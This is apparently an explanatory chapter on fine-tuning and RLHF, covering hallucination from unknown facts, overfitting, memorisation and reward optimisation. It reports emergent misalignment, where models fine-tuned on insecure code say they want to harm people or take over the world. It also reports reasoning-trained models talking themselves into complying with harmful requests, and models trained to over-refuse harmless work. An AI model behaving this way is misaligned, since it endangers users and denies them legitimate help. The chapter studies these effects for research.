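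Gekhman and colleagues tested the argument directly. For each question, they prompted PaLM 2-S in ten ways and collected 170 answers. If none was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned models on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each model on new questions.

The harm came late. The model learned the known examples first and the unknown ones much more slowly. After five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on new questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Deleting the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and the unknown examples had become clearly harmful. The team summarised the pattern with a linear equation:

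$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. Learning another tenth of the dataset adds 0.73 percentage points to accuracy if those examples were known and subtracts 0.83 if they were not. The equation accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

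When the training set consisted entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on questions the model had always answered correctly before fine-tuning fell from 95.6 per cent at the early stopping point to 55.8 per cent at the end. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data, so training on the locations of obscure places could make answers about who founded a company less accurate.

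### Guessing or forgetting

Schulman's explanation is that the model learns a habit of guessing, but the same results could arise if new facts overwrote old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They first reproduced the harm in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when they trained only on known facts.

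They then taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the damage came from a general habit of guessing, it should be the same in either case, because the model learns equally many facts that it had no way of knowing. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by 0 to 4 points with the codes. With 10,000 places, it fell by 10.3 points with the realistic names. The drop shrank to 7.2 points when one piece of each name was replaced with a code-like piece, to 3.8 when two were replaced, and to 2.1 with pure codes.

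This is good evidence for interference, in which learning about one name disturbs what the model has stored about similar names. It is weaker evidence against Schulman's account, because a model could learn to guess about strings that look like codes without guessing about cities. Kaplan and colleagues also counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before, so they measured forgetting, whereas Schulman was mainly concerned with questions that the model could never answer. On those questions, Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Kang and colleagues that fits Schulman's prediction, which is that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses its training data gave to unfamiliar examples.

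In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) ran the test on ordinary assistant data instead of trivia. They broke about 3,500 crowd-written answers into individual claims and questioned the pretrained Qwen 3 4B about each one. It consistently recalled 79 per cent of the claims that required knowledge. A second model then rewrote the answers to leave out the other 21 per cent, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained.

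Wikipedia supported 36 per cent of the claims in the model's biographies of 500 people after standard SFT, and 56 per cent after SFT on the rewritten answers. But SFT on the rewritten answers also raised the number of people the model refused to write about from 4 to 252, and halved the total number of supported claims. The model also refused some harmless requests, including creative writing. Readers who want as many true statements as possible might prefer the model trained with standard SFT.

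In a controlled version, Becker and colleagues used the same prompts each time, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only which claims stayed in the answers. When all the claims that needed knowledge were within the model's knowledge, it refused 214 of the 500 biographies. When half were, it refused 13, and when none were, it refused 4. The number of claims per answer also differed somewhat between versions, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Interference between similar facts doesn't obviously explain it either. A habit of guessing does explain it, because refusals can teach a model to stay within its knowledge only if the other demonstrations also stay within it.

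### Paying for "I don't know"

Developers can include "I don't know" as an answer in the demonstrations. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which the model did not know half the answers and replaced those answers with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0 to 61.8 per cent and stayed there however long training continued. But the model answered only 58.7 per cent of the questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell to about 36 per cent. The method also requires testing what the model already knows, which took 170 answers per question.

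Reinforcement learning doesn't need the map, because it scores the model's own answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and declining scores 0. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of $2p-1$, so the model should decline whenever $p$ is below one half. If declining scores $a$ instead, the model should answer only when $p$ exceeds $(1+a)/2$, which is 0.75 when $a=0.5$.

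If declining to answer scores the same as a wrong answer, though, guessing is never worse and usually better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most training and evaluation works this way, like an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared the two scoring rules and several other kinds of training. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions that the model answered from memory. The last column gives the share of responses that were neither correct nor wrong.

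| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| RLHF | 20.7 | 57.8 | 21.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, declining scored as wrong | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, declining scored as 0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

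SFT and reinforcement learning with two scores both stopped the model from ever declining to answer. With three scores, the model gave nearly as many correct answers as before training and less than half as many wrong ones. So the benefit came from the reward for declining, and reinforcement learning without it made the model wrong more often. These rewards also depended on checking answers against known ones, which human raters often can't do. Schulman warned that RLHF rewards whatever sounds convincing to them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) says RLHF's effect on hallucination is still debated.

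Rewarding a model for declining to answer can also make it decline too often. The algorithm in *TruthRL* compares each answer with others to the same question. If all the answers in a group are either wrong or refusals, the refusals always score higher. *KARL* (2026) reports that this can make a model decline so often early in training that every answer in a group is a refusal. The scores are then identical, so the model has nothing to learn from. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for declining cut wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

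### Copied bugs

Models also imitate mistakes that they are able to avoid. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) showed this with Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained code with subtle bugs than when it contained correct code. This difference remained when Codex was told to write correct code, and it grew with model size.

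A model that continues buggy code with more bugs is imitating its training data accurately, as it is when it elaborates on an invented fact. On GitHub, a file with bugs at the top is more likely to have bugs further down, and a larger model is better at recognising the signs of buggy code.

### When a narrow flaw spreads

Codex's bugs affected only its code, but training on flawed code can also change a model's behaviour outside coding. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several thousand coding examples whose answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for. The resulting model wrote insecure code, and when asked about unrelated subjects, it sometimes said that it wanted to harm people or take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. A version trained on secure code did not do this. The researchers named the effect emergent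 misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known rate, 20 per cent of answers, came from eight questions that the original team had picked because they gave interesting results. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance. They also wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete. A DeepSeek model trained on secure code completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, the same model described tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life.

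They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less general than its reputation suggests. Of 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one run.

The effect came late, like the harm from unknown facts. In one run, the DeepSeek model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40 with no significant sign of misalignment, but misalignment then rose sharply. Across the affected runs, stopping before the difference became statistically significant on this test kept an average of 93 per cent of the task performance. That is encouraging, though a smaller difference may still have been present. When the team trained on medical data, the narrow skill and the wider damage were harder to separate.

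Some reported findings about the effect may come from how researchers measured it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. Only 40 examples of sound advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the second round could make the model misaligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment also shifts substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

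Even in its reduced form, the effect is a problem for the idea that SFT merely copies. The loss covers only the prompts in the dataset, so it doesn't distinguish a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise decent from one that is malicious in general, provided both fit the coding examples equally well. The model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises. "Copying" fairly describes what SFT rewards on the training prompts, but elsewhere the model may carry over the tone of its demonstrations, their readiness to answer, or something closer to the character of a person who would write them.

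Researchers disagree about why models sometimes learn the broad version. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, some think fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona already latent in the model, while others attribute the result to the intentions that the data imply or to the training process itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test prompts before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict its scores on them afterwards. This suggests that the outcome depends partly on the starting model.

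Replacing SFT may not avoid the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) lists studies that produced the same effect with other training algorithms and objectives.

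## Overfitting in supervised fine-tuning

The damage from unknown facts and from insecure code came late in training, after the models had learned most of what they could from their demonstrations. This timing fits the usual picture of overfitting, but researchers use the word for three different things, any of which can happen without the others. A model may give lower probability to demonstrations kept out of training, which appears as a rising validation loss. The answers it generates may get worse. Or it may memorise a training example, which means it can reproduce the example nearly word for word because it was trained on it.

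Small datasets and repeated passes encourage overfitting. InstructGPT's largest version had 175 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on about 13,000 demonstrations. On the first pass through a dataset, called an epoch, every example is new, so the model improves mostly by learning what the examples have in common. On later passes it can also lower the loss by memorising the exact words of each example, including a labeller's favourite phrase or typing error. The loss on a demonstration reaches zero only when every token in it has a probability of 1, so training keeps pushing those probabilities up. A smaller dataset has fewer examples to counteract the quirks of any one of them, and the same amount of training repeats each example more often.

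### Worse loss, better answers

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's supervised models for 16 epochs. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the validation loss showed overfitting after one epoch, but training for more epochs improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings. They therefore chose their final supervised model by its reward score rather than its validation loss.

A model's loss on held-out text can rise while its output improves, because the loss depends on the probabilities the model assigns, while a reader sees only the text it generates. Suppose a held-out text has ten positions with one right token each. At every position, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.50. Its average loss is 0.80, and at a temperature of zero it gets all ten wrong. After more training, it gives the right token 0.90 at nine positions and 0.0001 at the tenth.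 It now gets nine right, but its average loss has risen to 1.02, because the single confident mistake has a loss of 9.21.

A model can have a high loss even when its answers are good. If demonstrators split evenly between two good wordings, a model that nearly always uses one of them has a much higher loss than a model that uses both, though readers would be just as happy with the first model's answers. Repeated passes over the training data tend to make a model more confident, much as a low temperature does, and this confidence may be part of what InstructGPT's labellers liked.

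*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) measured the first effect in pretraining. When a model with a billion parameters was trained for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens, its validation loss rose, but the gap between its loss on the right and wrong options in multiple-choice questions kept widening. Models in the study eventually got worse at writing code too, but usually well after their validation loss began to rise.

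*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) found a pattern like InstructGPT's when fine-tuning Mistral 7B on 4,000 examples. Validation loss was lowest after epoch 2, but the model's length-adjusted win rate against comparison answers to 100 held-out prompts was highest after epoch 11.

Validation loss can still help a developer choose between training runs, even if it is a poor guide to when to stop one. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared runs that used the same model, dataset and training recipe. Runs with lower validation loss tended to give better answers. The rank correlations between loss and answer quality ranged from -0.38 to -0.88, where -1 would mean that lower loss always went with better answers.

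A model can get better at new problems even while memorising its whole training dataset. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions (chains of thought) and tested them on hard mathematics and science questions. In one comparison, each run made 51,200 updates, one example at a time. Olmo3-7B averaged 17 per cent after one pass through 51,200 examples and 39 per cent after 32 passes through 1,600. Its validation loss was still rising at the end of the 32 passes. By then, its most likely next token matched the training text almost everywhere, so it could recite most of its demonstrations at a temperature of zero.

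Much of this improvement may have come from learning to finish answers. Models finished 24 per cent of their answers after one epoch of training and 89 per cent after 32, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. The benefit of repetition also had a limit. Qwen3-4B's score peaked at 29 per cent with eight passes through 6,400 examples and fell to 12 per cent with 128 passes through 400, though having fewer distinct examples may have contributed to the fall.

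### A dip that looks like overfitting

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that a model that has trained too little can easily look overfitted. They fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems. A larger model had written the solutions, including its long chains of thought, and the team kept only those with correct final answers. Training lasted eight epochs of 80 steps each. The table gives average scores from three runs, in per cent, and the average length of the answers to the science questions.

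| Steps | Epochs | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions | Tokens per science answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 | 1 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 320 | 4 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 8 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

After one epoch, the model appears to have overfitted to mathematics: it improves greatly in mathematics and slightly in programming and science, but gets worse at following instructions. Seven epochs later, it beats the original model on everything in the table. Performance is lowest a quarter of the way through the first epoch, before the model has seen any example twice, so repetition can't have caused the decline.

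A better explanation, suggested by the answer lengths, is that the model first learned to write long answers like those in its demonstrations, and only later learned to use the length. On one geometry problem, the version from step 40 derived an unmanageable equation, repeatedly wrote that it was stuck and ran out of tokens. The version from step 640 made an arithmetic error, but it found that two methods gave different results, traced the faulty step and corrected it.

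A low learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the parameters smaller, is a common precaution against overfitting. Here, training at a fifth of the usual rate kept the model in the dip, and its score for following instructions was still only 42 per cent after two epochs.

Training on programming solutions instead of mathematics produced a similar dip and recovery, and so did training another model, Granite 4.1 8B, on the mathematics data. Granite finished well above its starting point in mathematics, programming and science, but 13 points below it in following instructions. Ren and colleagues suggest that this pattern is one reason earlier studies concluded that SFT doesn't generalise, a conclusion that is still disputed.

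In a direct test of repetition, one model was trained on 2,500 examples eight times and another on 20,000 examples once, both in 640 steps of 32 examples. The model trained on fewer examples did better on nearly every test, scoring 62 per cent against 48 on competition mathematics and 60 against 47 on science. The exception was a test of recognising false statements, where it scored 73 per cent against 75.

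Training on all 20,000 examples eight times was better still, at 66 and 63 per cent. Ren and colleagues credit the greater variety of examples. But that run also used 256 examples per step instead of 32, so it processed eight times as much text as either of the others. The improvement could have come from the variety, the extra text, or both.

### What it took to overfit

To find out when real overfitting would set in, the team doubled the training to 16 epochs. With the usual schedule, in which the learning rate shrinks towards zero, most scores held steady or kept improving. With a constant learning rate, some scores slipped late in training. Performance fell broadly only when the team kept the rate constant and also doubled it.

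Under that harshest schedule, the programming score peaked at 51 per cent after four epochs and ended at 31, below the pretrained model's 38. The score on competition mathematics, the subject of the training data, fell from 57 to 37 per cent. The answers also became long again. Some of this may be instability rather than overfitting, because the science score was 55, 42, 57 and then 50 per cent in the last four tests, and steady overfitting would not produce such swings.

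The quality of the solutions mattered more than these schedules suggest. Ren and colleagues replaced the model-written solutions with human ones for the same problems. The human solutions were short and often skipped steps. The programming score fell from 37.5 per cent to 6.5 per cent early in training and recovered only to 20 per cent by the end. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because training on short, clean summaries of the model-written solutions raised the score to 40 per cent.

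The quality of a training solution depends on more than whether its final answer is right. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one model on solutions with correct final answers and another on solutions with wrong ones. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong answers did better on two of the three tests, including science, where it scored 29 per cent against the other model's 23. They suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems, and that a serious attempt at a hard problem is useful to train on even when it fails.

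Weaker models got much less from the same data. After eight epochs, Qwen3-1.7B had become slightly worse at mathematics, programming and science, though its score on a broad knowledge test rose from 22 to 34 per cent. Its science answers still averaged 28,000 tokens. On one problem it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached its length limit. It had copied the wording of careful checking without learning to check, just as the models that imitated ChatGPT had copied its lists and confident tone.

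Parameter count is only a rough guide to which models will benefit. Ren and colleagues also trained models on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. This training alone raised Qwen3-14B's score on competition mathematics from 15 to 42 per cent. InternLM2.5-20B is larger but started out much weaker at mathematics, and its score rose only from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent.

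The training that improved Qwen3-14B's reasoning also made it less safe. GPT-4.1 graded the model's answers to 300 harmful requests, and only the most harmful grade counted as a success for the attacker. The success rate rose from 20.0 to 53.7 per cent after training with chains of thought, but only to 23.3 per cent after training on the same problems and solutions without them.

The demonstrations contained nothing harmful, so the model can't have copied this behaviour directly. Instead, its reasoning about such requests changed. A search for set phrases found it talking itself into compliance, for example with "for educational purposes", in 67 per cent of answers, up from 6 per cent before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist until it found a way round an obstacle, and that it came to treat its own reluctance as another obstacle. Validation loss would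 not reveal this, because the held-out demonstrations are mathematics problems too.

### Memorised text

A model can reproduce a training example without having memorised it. For example, any competent model will close the bracket after `range(10`. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) therefore used a counterfactual definition. They split each example into a prompt and a target, and counted it as memorised if a model trained on it completes the prompt with the target but a model trained on the same data without that example does not.

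Retraining a model for every example would have taken far too much compute, so they used one control model that had seen none of the test examples. They sampled at a temperature of zero and counted an output as a copy if editing at most a tenth of the text would make it match the target exactly. They also excluded very short targets and those that a model could copy from the prompt.

Most of the test examples were short Python programs that Gemini Ultra had written around an invented cryptography library. In a second set of programs, the team planted 100 made-up file paths that resembled private information, such as a folder with a person's name. Each path appeared about 15 times. The team used both sets for SFT, for training a reward model that then guided reinforcement learning, and for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that trains the policy directly on preference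 data.

| Training | Model | Programs memorised (%) | File paths reproduced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6 | 50 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2 | 0.6 |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5 | 0.6 |

The reward model had learned its data well and clearly separated the programs labelled good from those labelled bad, but it gives the policy only one number for each answer the policy writes. Suppose a target has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 under the policy. The policy would write the target about once in ten billion attempts, so it would almost certainly never receive a score for it. SFT doesn't depend on the policy writing the target, because its loss contains the target and raises the probability of every token in it from the first pass. IPO also trains on the text of the answers, which explains how it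 can memorise whole programs, though its low rate for file paths shows that it doesn't copy everything as readily as SFT.

The training runs differed in more than their objective. Reinforcement learning ran for about 11 epochs, against 18 for SFT, with a learning rate more than a thousand times lower, and it started from a different version of Gemini Nano-1. The SFT was also harsh enough to damage the model, which could then fill in a missing line of ordinary code 51 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for the control model. The IPO results come from a different family of models. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the gap between 17.6 and 0.9 per cent is due to the objective. Still, when Pappu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for 177 epochs with a reward model trained only on the programs with file paths, they found no clear case of memorisation.

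Later reinforcement learning doesn't reliably erase what a model memorised during SFT. After SFT on the test programs, one model had memorised 319 of them. After reinforcement learning on other data, it could still reproduce between 43 and 47 per cent of these, although the paper's abstract describes this as a majority. The strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point, made little difference.

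After SFT, the model reproduced the file paths in 55 per cent of cases. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty left this rate unchanged, while the weakest penalty reduced it to 13 per cent. But the weakest penalty also cut the model's success at filling in a missing line of code from 51 to 22 per cent, so the drop in reproduced paths seems to be part of a broader loss of what the model had learned.

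### Detecting and limiting overfitting

Since the loss can be misleading, the most direct test is to have the model answer prompts it hasn't trained on and judge the answers. *Instruct-SkillMix* did this after every epoch with only 100 prompts, which kept the cost low. A reward model can score the answers, as one did for InstructGPT, but reward models can overfit too. The held-out prompts should also be separate from the training data. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split the data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both sets.

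The test needs to cover more than the skill in the demonstrations. A developer who had tested Ren and colleagues' model only on mathematics would have missed the rise in harmful answers. Kaplan and colleagues found a less obvious decline when they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 ordinary instructions. Its accuracy on facts it had already learned rose from 82 to 87 per cent by the third epoch, then fell to 80 per cent by the fifth.

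In that case, stopping after three epochs would have been best. Early stopping is easy, because the developer only has to save the model at intervals and keep the best version. But a developer can stop too soon, and stopping at the first fall in Ren and colleagues' scores would have meant keeping a model from before the improvement began. For long chains of thought, Kopiczko and colleagues propose tracking how often the model's top prediction matches the training text, and adding epochs until that figure approaches 100 per cent. This rule would have stopped training slightly late for Qwen3-4B, which performed best when the figure was 96 per cent.

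Other methods change the training itself. Ouyang and colleagues used dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero at each step (20 per cent in their case) so that the model can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Ren and colleagues' stress test supports lowering the learning rate as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues limited the loss of known facts by freezing part of the network, which left accuracy at 86 per cent after five epochs. Self-distillation, which keeps the model's predictions close to its earlier ones, left accuracy at 85 per cent.

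More varied data also helps, and removing near-duplicates is one way to get it. For InstructGPT, OpenAI dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and accepted at most 200 from each user. It also removed personal information from the training prompts, which is safer than relying on later training to make a model forget it.

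## Optimising a model against a learned reward

Early stopping, dropout and varied data can limit overfitting, but SFT still trains the policy to imitate the demonstrators' answers, including the bad ones. RLHF instead uses people's choices between answers to train a reward model, then trains the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### The steps of RLHF

RLHF normally starts with a model that has already been through SFT and continues in five steps:

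1. The developer samples two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. Labellers choose the answers they prefer.
3. A reward model learns to predict those choices.
4. The policy answers new prompts, and the reward model scores each answer.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers that scored well more likely and answers that scored badly less likely.

Steps 4 and 5 can repeat for thousands of batches without new human labels. The developer may then return to step 1, because the updated policy writes answers unlike those the labellers compared. Stiennon and colleagues did this with their Reddit summariser. They gathered a total of 64,832 comparisons between summaries from the current policy, the original supervised model, the Reddit posters and several baselines.

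In earlier work on summarisation, labellers and researchers judged quality differently, and the model learned to write summaries that only the labellers liked. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent.

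For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, but the pairs overlap heavily. According to Lambert, shuffling them all into the dataset made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI kept the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses.

### Turning choices into scores

Since even careful judges disagree, a reward model predicts how likely a judge is to prefer one answer to another. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score $r$ and makes the probability depend only on the difference between two scores:

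$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the earlier example, half the demonstrations gave answer A (accurate and concise), 30 per cent gave B (accurate but padded) and 20 per cent gave C (with an invented fact). If their rewards are 2, 1 and −1, a judge should prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, B to C 88 per cent of the time and A to C 95 per cent of the time. Adding 10 to all three rewards would not change these percentages, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues chose it so that the human-written summaries scored 0 on average.

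The reward model is usually a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer that produces one number for the whole answer. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. With the rewards above, a label that prefers A to C adds only 0.05 to the loss, while a label that prefers C to A adds 3.05. If judges choose A in 95 of 100 comparisons with C, the best-fitting difference is $\ln(95/5)\approx 2.9$. If they choose A every time, no finite difference is large enough, and further training keeps widening it. Lambert notes that developers usually train reward models for only one epoch to avoid overfitting.

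A Bradley-Terry score measures how reliably judges prefer an answer, which isn't quite the same as how much better the answer is. Suppose 40 per cent of judges miss the invented fact in C and choose between A and C at random, while the rest always choose A. A then wins 80 per cent of the time, and the difference in reward falls to 1.4, even though the answers haven't changed. The Bradley-Terry model also can't represent circular preferences, where judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

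### Reward minus a penalty

The policy could now simply maximise its average score, but the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers and may score unfamiliar ones badly wrong. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

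$\beta$ controls how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the reference model. In practice, the training software subtracts $\beta\ln(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ from the reward of each sampled answer. Calculating this penalty requires only the probability of that answer under the two models.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model saw in training, and it encourages the policy to keep exploring instead of settling on a single kind of answer. The first reason is weaker when the reward comes from an automatic check such as a unit test, which doesn't become less accurate on unusual programs the way a learned score can. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have switched the penalty off.

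### What ideal training would produce

The objective has an exact solution. Call $r-\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ an answer's penalised reward. If one answer has a higher penalised reward than another, moving a little probability to it raises the objective. The move also raises the answer's own penalty, so its advantage shrinks. No improvement remains once all answers have the same penalised reward, and solving for the policy at that point gives

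$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. The table shows the result for the example, with perfect SFT as the reference model.

| $\beta$ | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | Average reward | KL divergence from reference |
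|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 25.0 | 6.1 | 1.57 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 80.6 | 17.8 | 1.6 | 1.77 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 92.4 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 1.92 | 0.46 |
| Approaching 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.69 |

At $\beta=1$, all three answers have a penalised reward of 1.52. A policy that always gave A would have a higher average reward of 2, but its penalty of 0.69 would reduce the total to 1.31.

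Optimising against the reward at $\beta=1$ cuts the share of users who get the invented fact from one in five under SFT to about one in 62, with no change to the demonstrations. Unlike lowering the temperature, this works even when the best answer isn't the most common one. In the earlier case, ten accurate wordings had 8 per cent each and one false claim had 20. Rewards of 2 for each accurate answer and −1 for the false one would cut the false claim's share to 1.2 per cent at $\beta=1$.

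Lambert shows that maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$, with the policy as the first argument. SFT minimises a KL divergence with the target as the first argument. If the policy can match its target exactly, both directions have the same minimum, so the results of SFT and RLHF differ only because their targets do. The target probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 per cent for SFT and 80.6, 17.8 and 1.6 per cent for RLHF.

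These are the results of perfect optimisation against a sound reward. If the reward model gave padded responses higher scores, the same formula would increase padding just as efficiently.

### The two gradients side by side

In practice, nobody can calculate $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Training approaches it in small steps, each along a gradient, the direction in which a change to the parameters improves the objective fastest. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets the gradients of SFT and reinforcement learning next to each other. Written as directions of improvement, and with a baseline $b$ added to the second, they are

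$$\text{SFT:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{Policy gradient:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The SFT gradient and the policy gradient both contain $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the change to the parameters that makes answer $y$ more likely. SFT averages this term over the demonstrations, each with a weight of 1. The policy gradient averages it over the model's own answers and weights each by its advantage, which is its reward minus the baseline. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes SFT as reinforcement learning on someone else's answers, with the advantage fixed at 1.

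The usual baseline is an estimate of the average reward for the prompt. Subtracting it doesn't change the expected gradient, but it makes each sample more informative. Without a baseline, B's reward of 1 would make B more likely every time the model sampled it, and only A's larger increases would eventually correct this.

To compare the two in the example, we give each answer its own adjustable number and use a softmax to convert these numbers into probabilities. We start from the policy that perfect SFT produces and use its average reward of 1.1 as the baseline. The gradient of the KL penalty is zero at this point because the policy still equals the reference model.

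| Answer | Probability (%) | SFT gradient | Advantage | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.45 |
| B | 30 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.03 |
| C | 20 | 0 | −2.1 | −0.42 |

SFT makes no further changes because the policy already matches the data. The policy gradient raises the probability of A, lowers that of C, and slightly lowers that of B, because B now has a slightly lower reward than the model's average answer.

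SFT lowers an answer's probability only by raising the probability of other answers, and nothing in its data marks C as an answer to avoid. Under the policy gradient, sampling C leads to an update that directly lowers C's probability. The policy also trains on text it generated, including its own mistakes, whereas SFT does not use this text.

The size of the update now also depends on the judges. If a demonstration contains "dismissed forty workers", the SFT loss treats "sacked" and "hired" alike. A reward model that learned from competent judges should score "sacked" about as highly as "dismissed" and "hired" far lower. The reward model scores the whole answer, so harmless words in a bad answer can lose probability along with the false one. This partly averages out over many samples, because the same words also appear in good answers.

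A policy can also learn answers that no demonstrator gave. Suppose it starts with a 1 per cent chance of producing answer D, which is better than any demonstration and has a reward of 4, while A, B and C share the other 99 per cent in their old proportions. The ideal policy gives D 10.7 per cent of the time at $\beta=1$ and 50.5 per cent at $\beta=0.5$. More SFT on the original demonstrations would push D's probability towards zero.

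But the policy has to sample D before the reward model can score it. The chance of sampling D at least once in 64 tries is about 47 per cent. If the reference model can never produce an answer, the probability of that answer stays at zero even in the ideal solution. Demonstrations remain the more direct way to teach such an answer.

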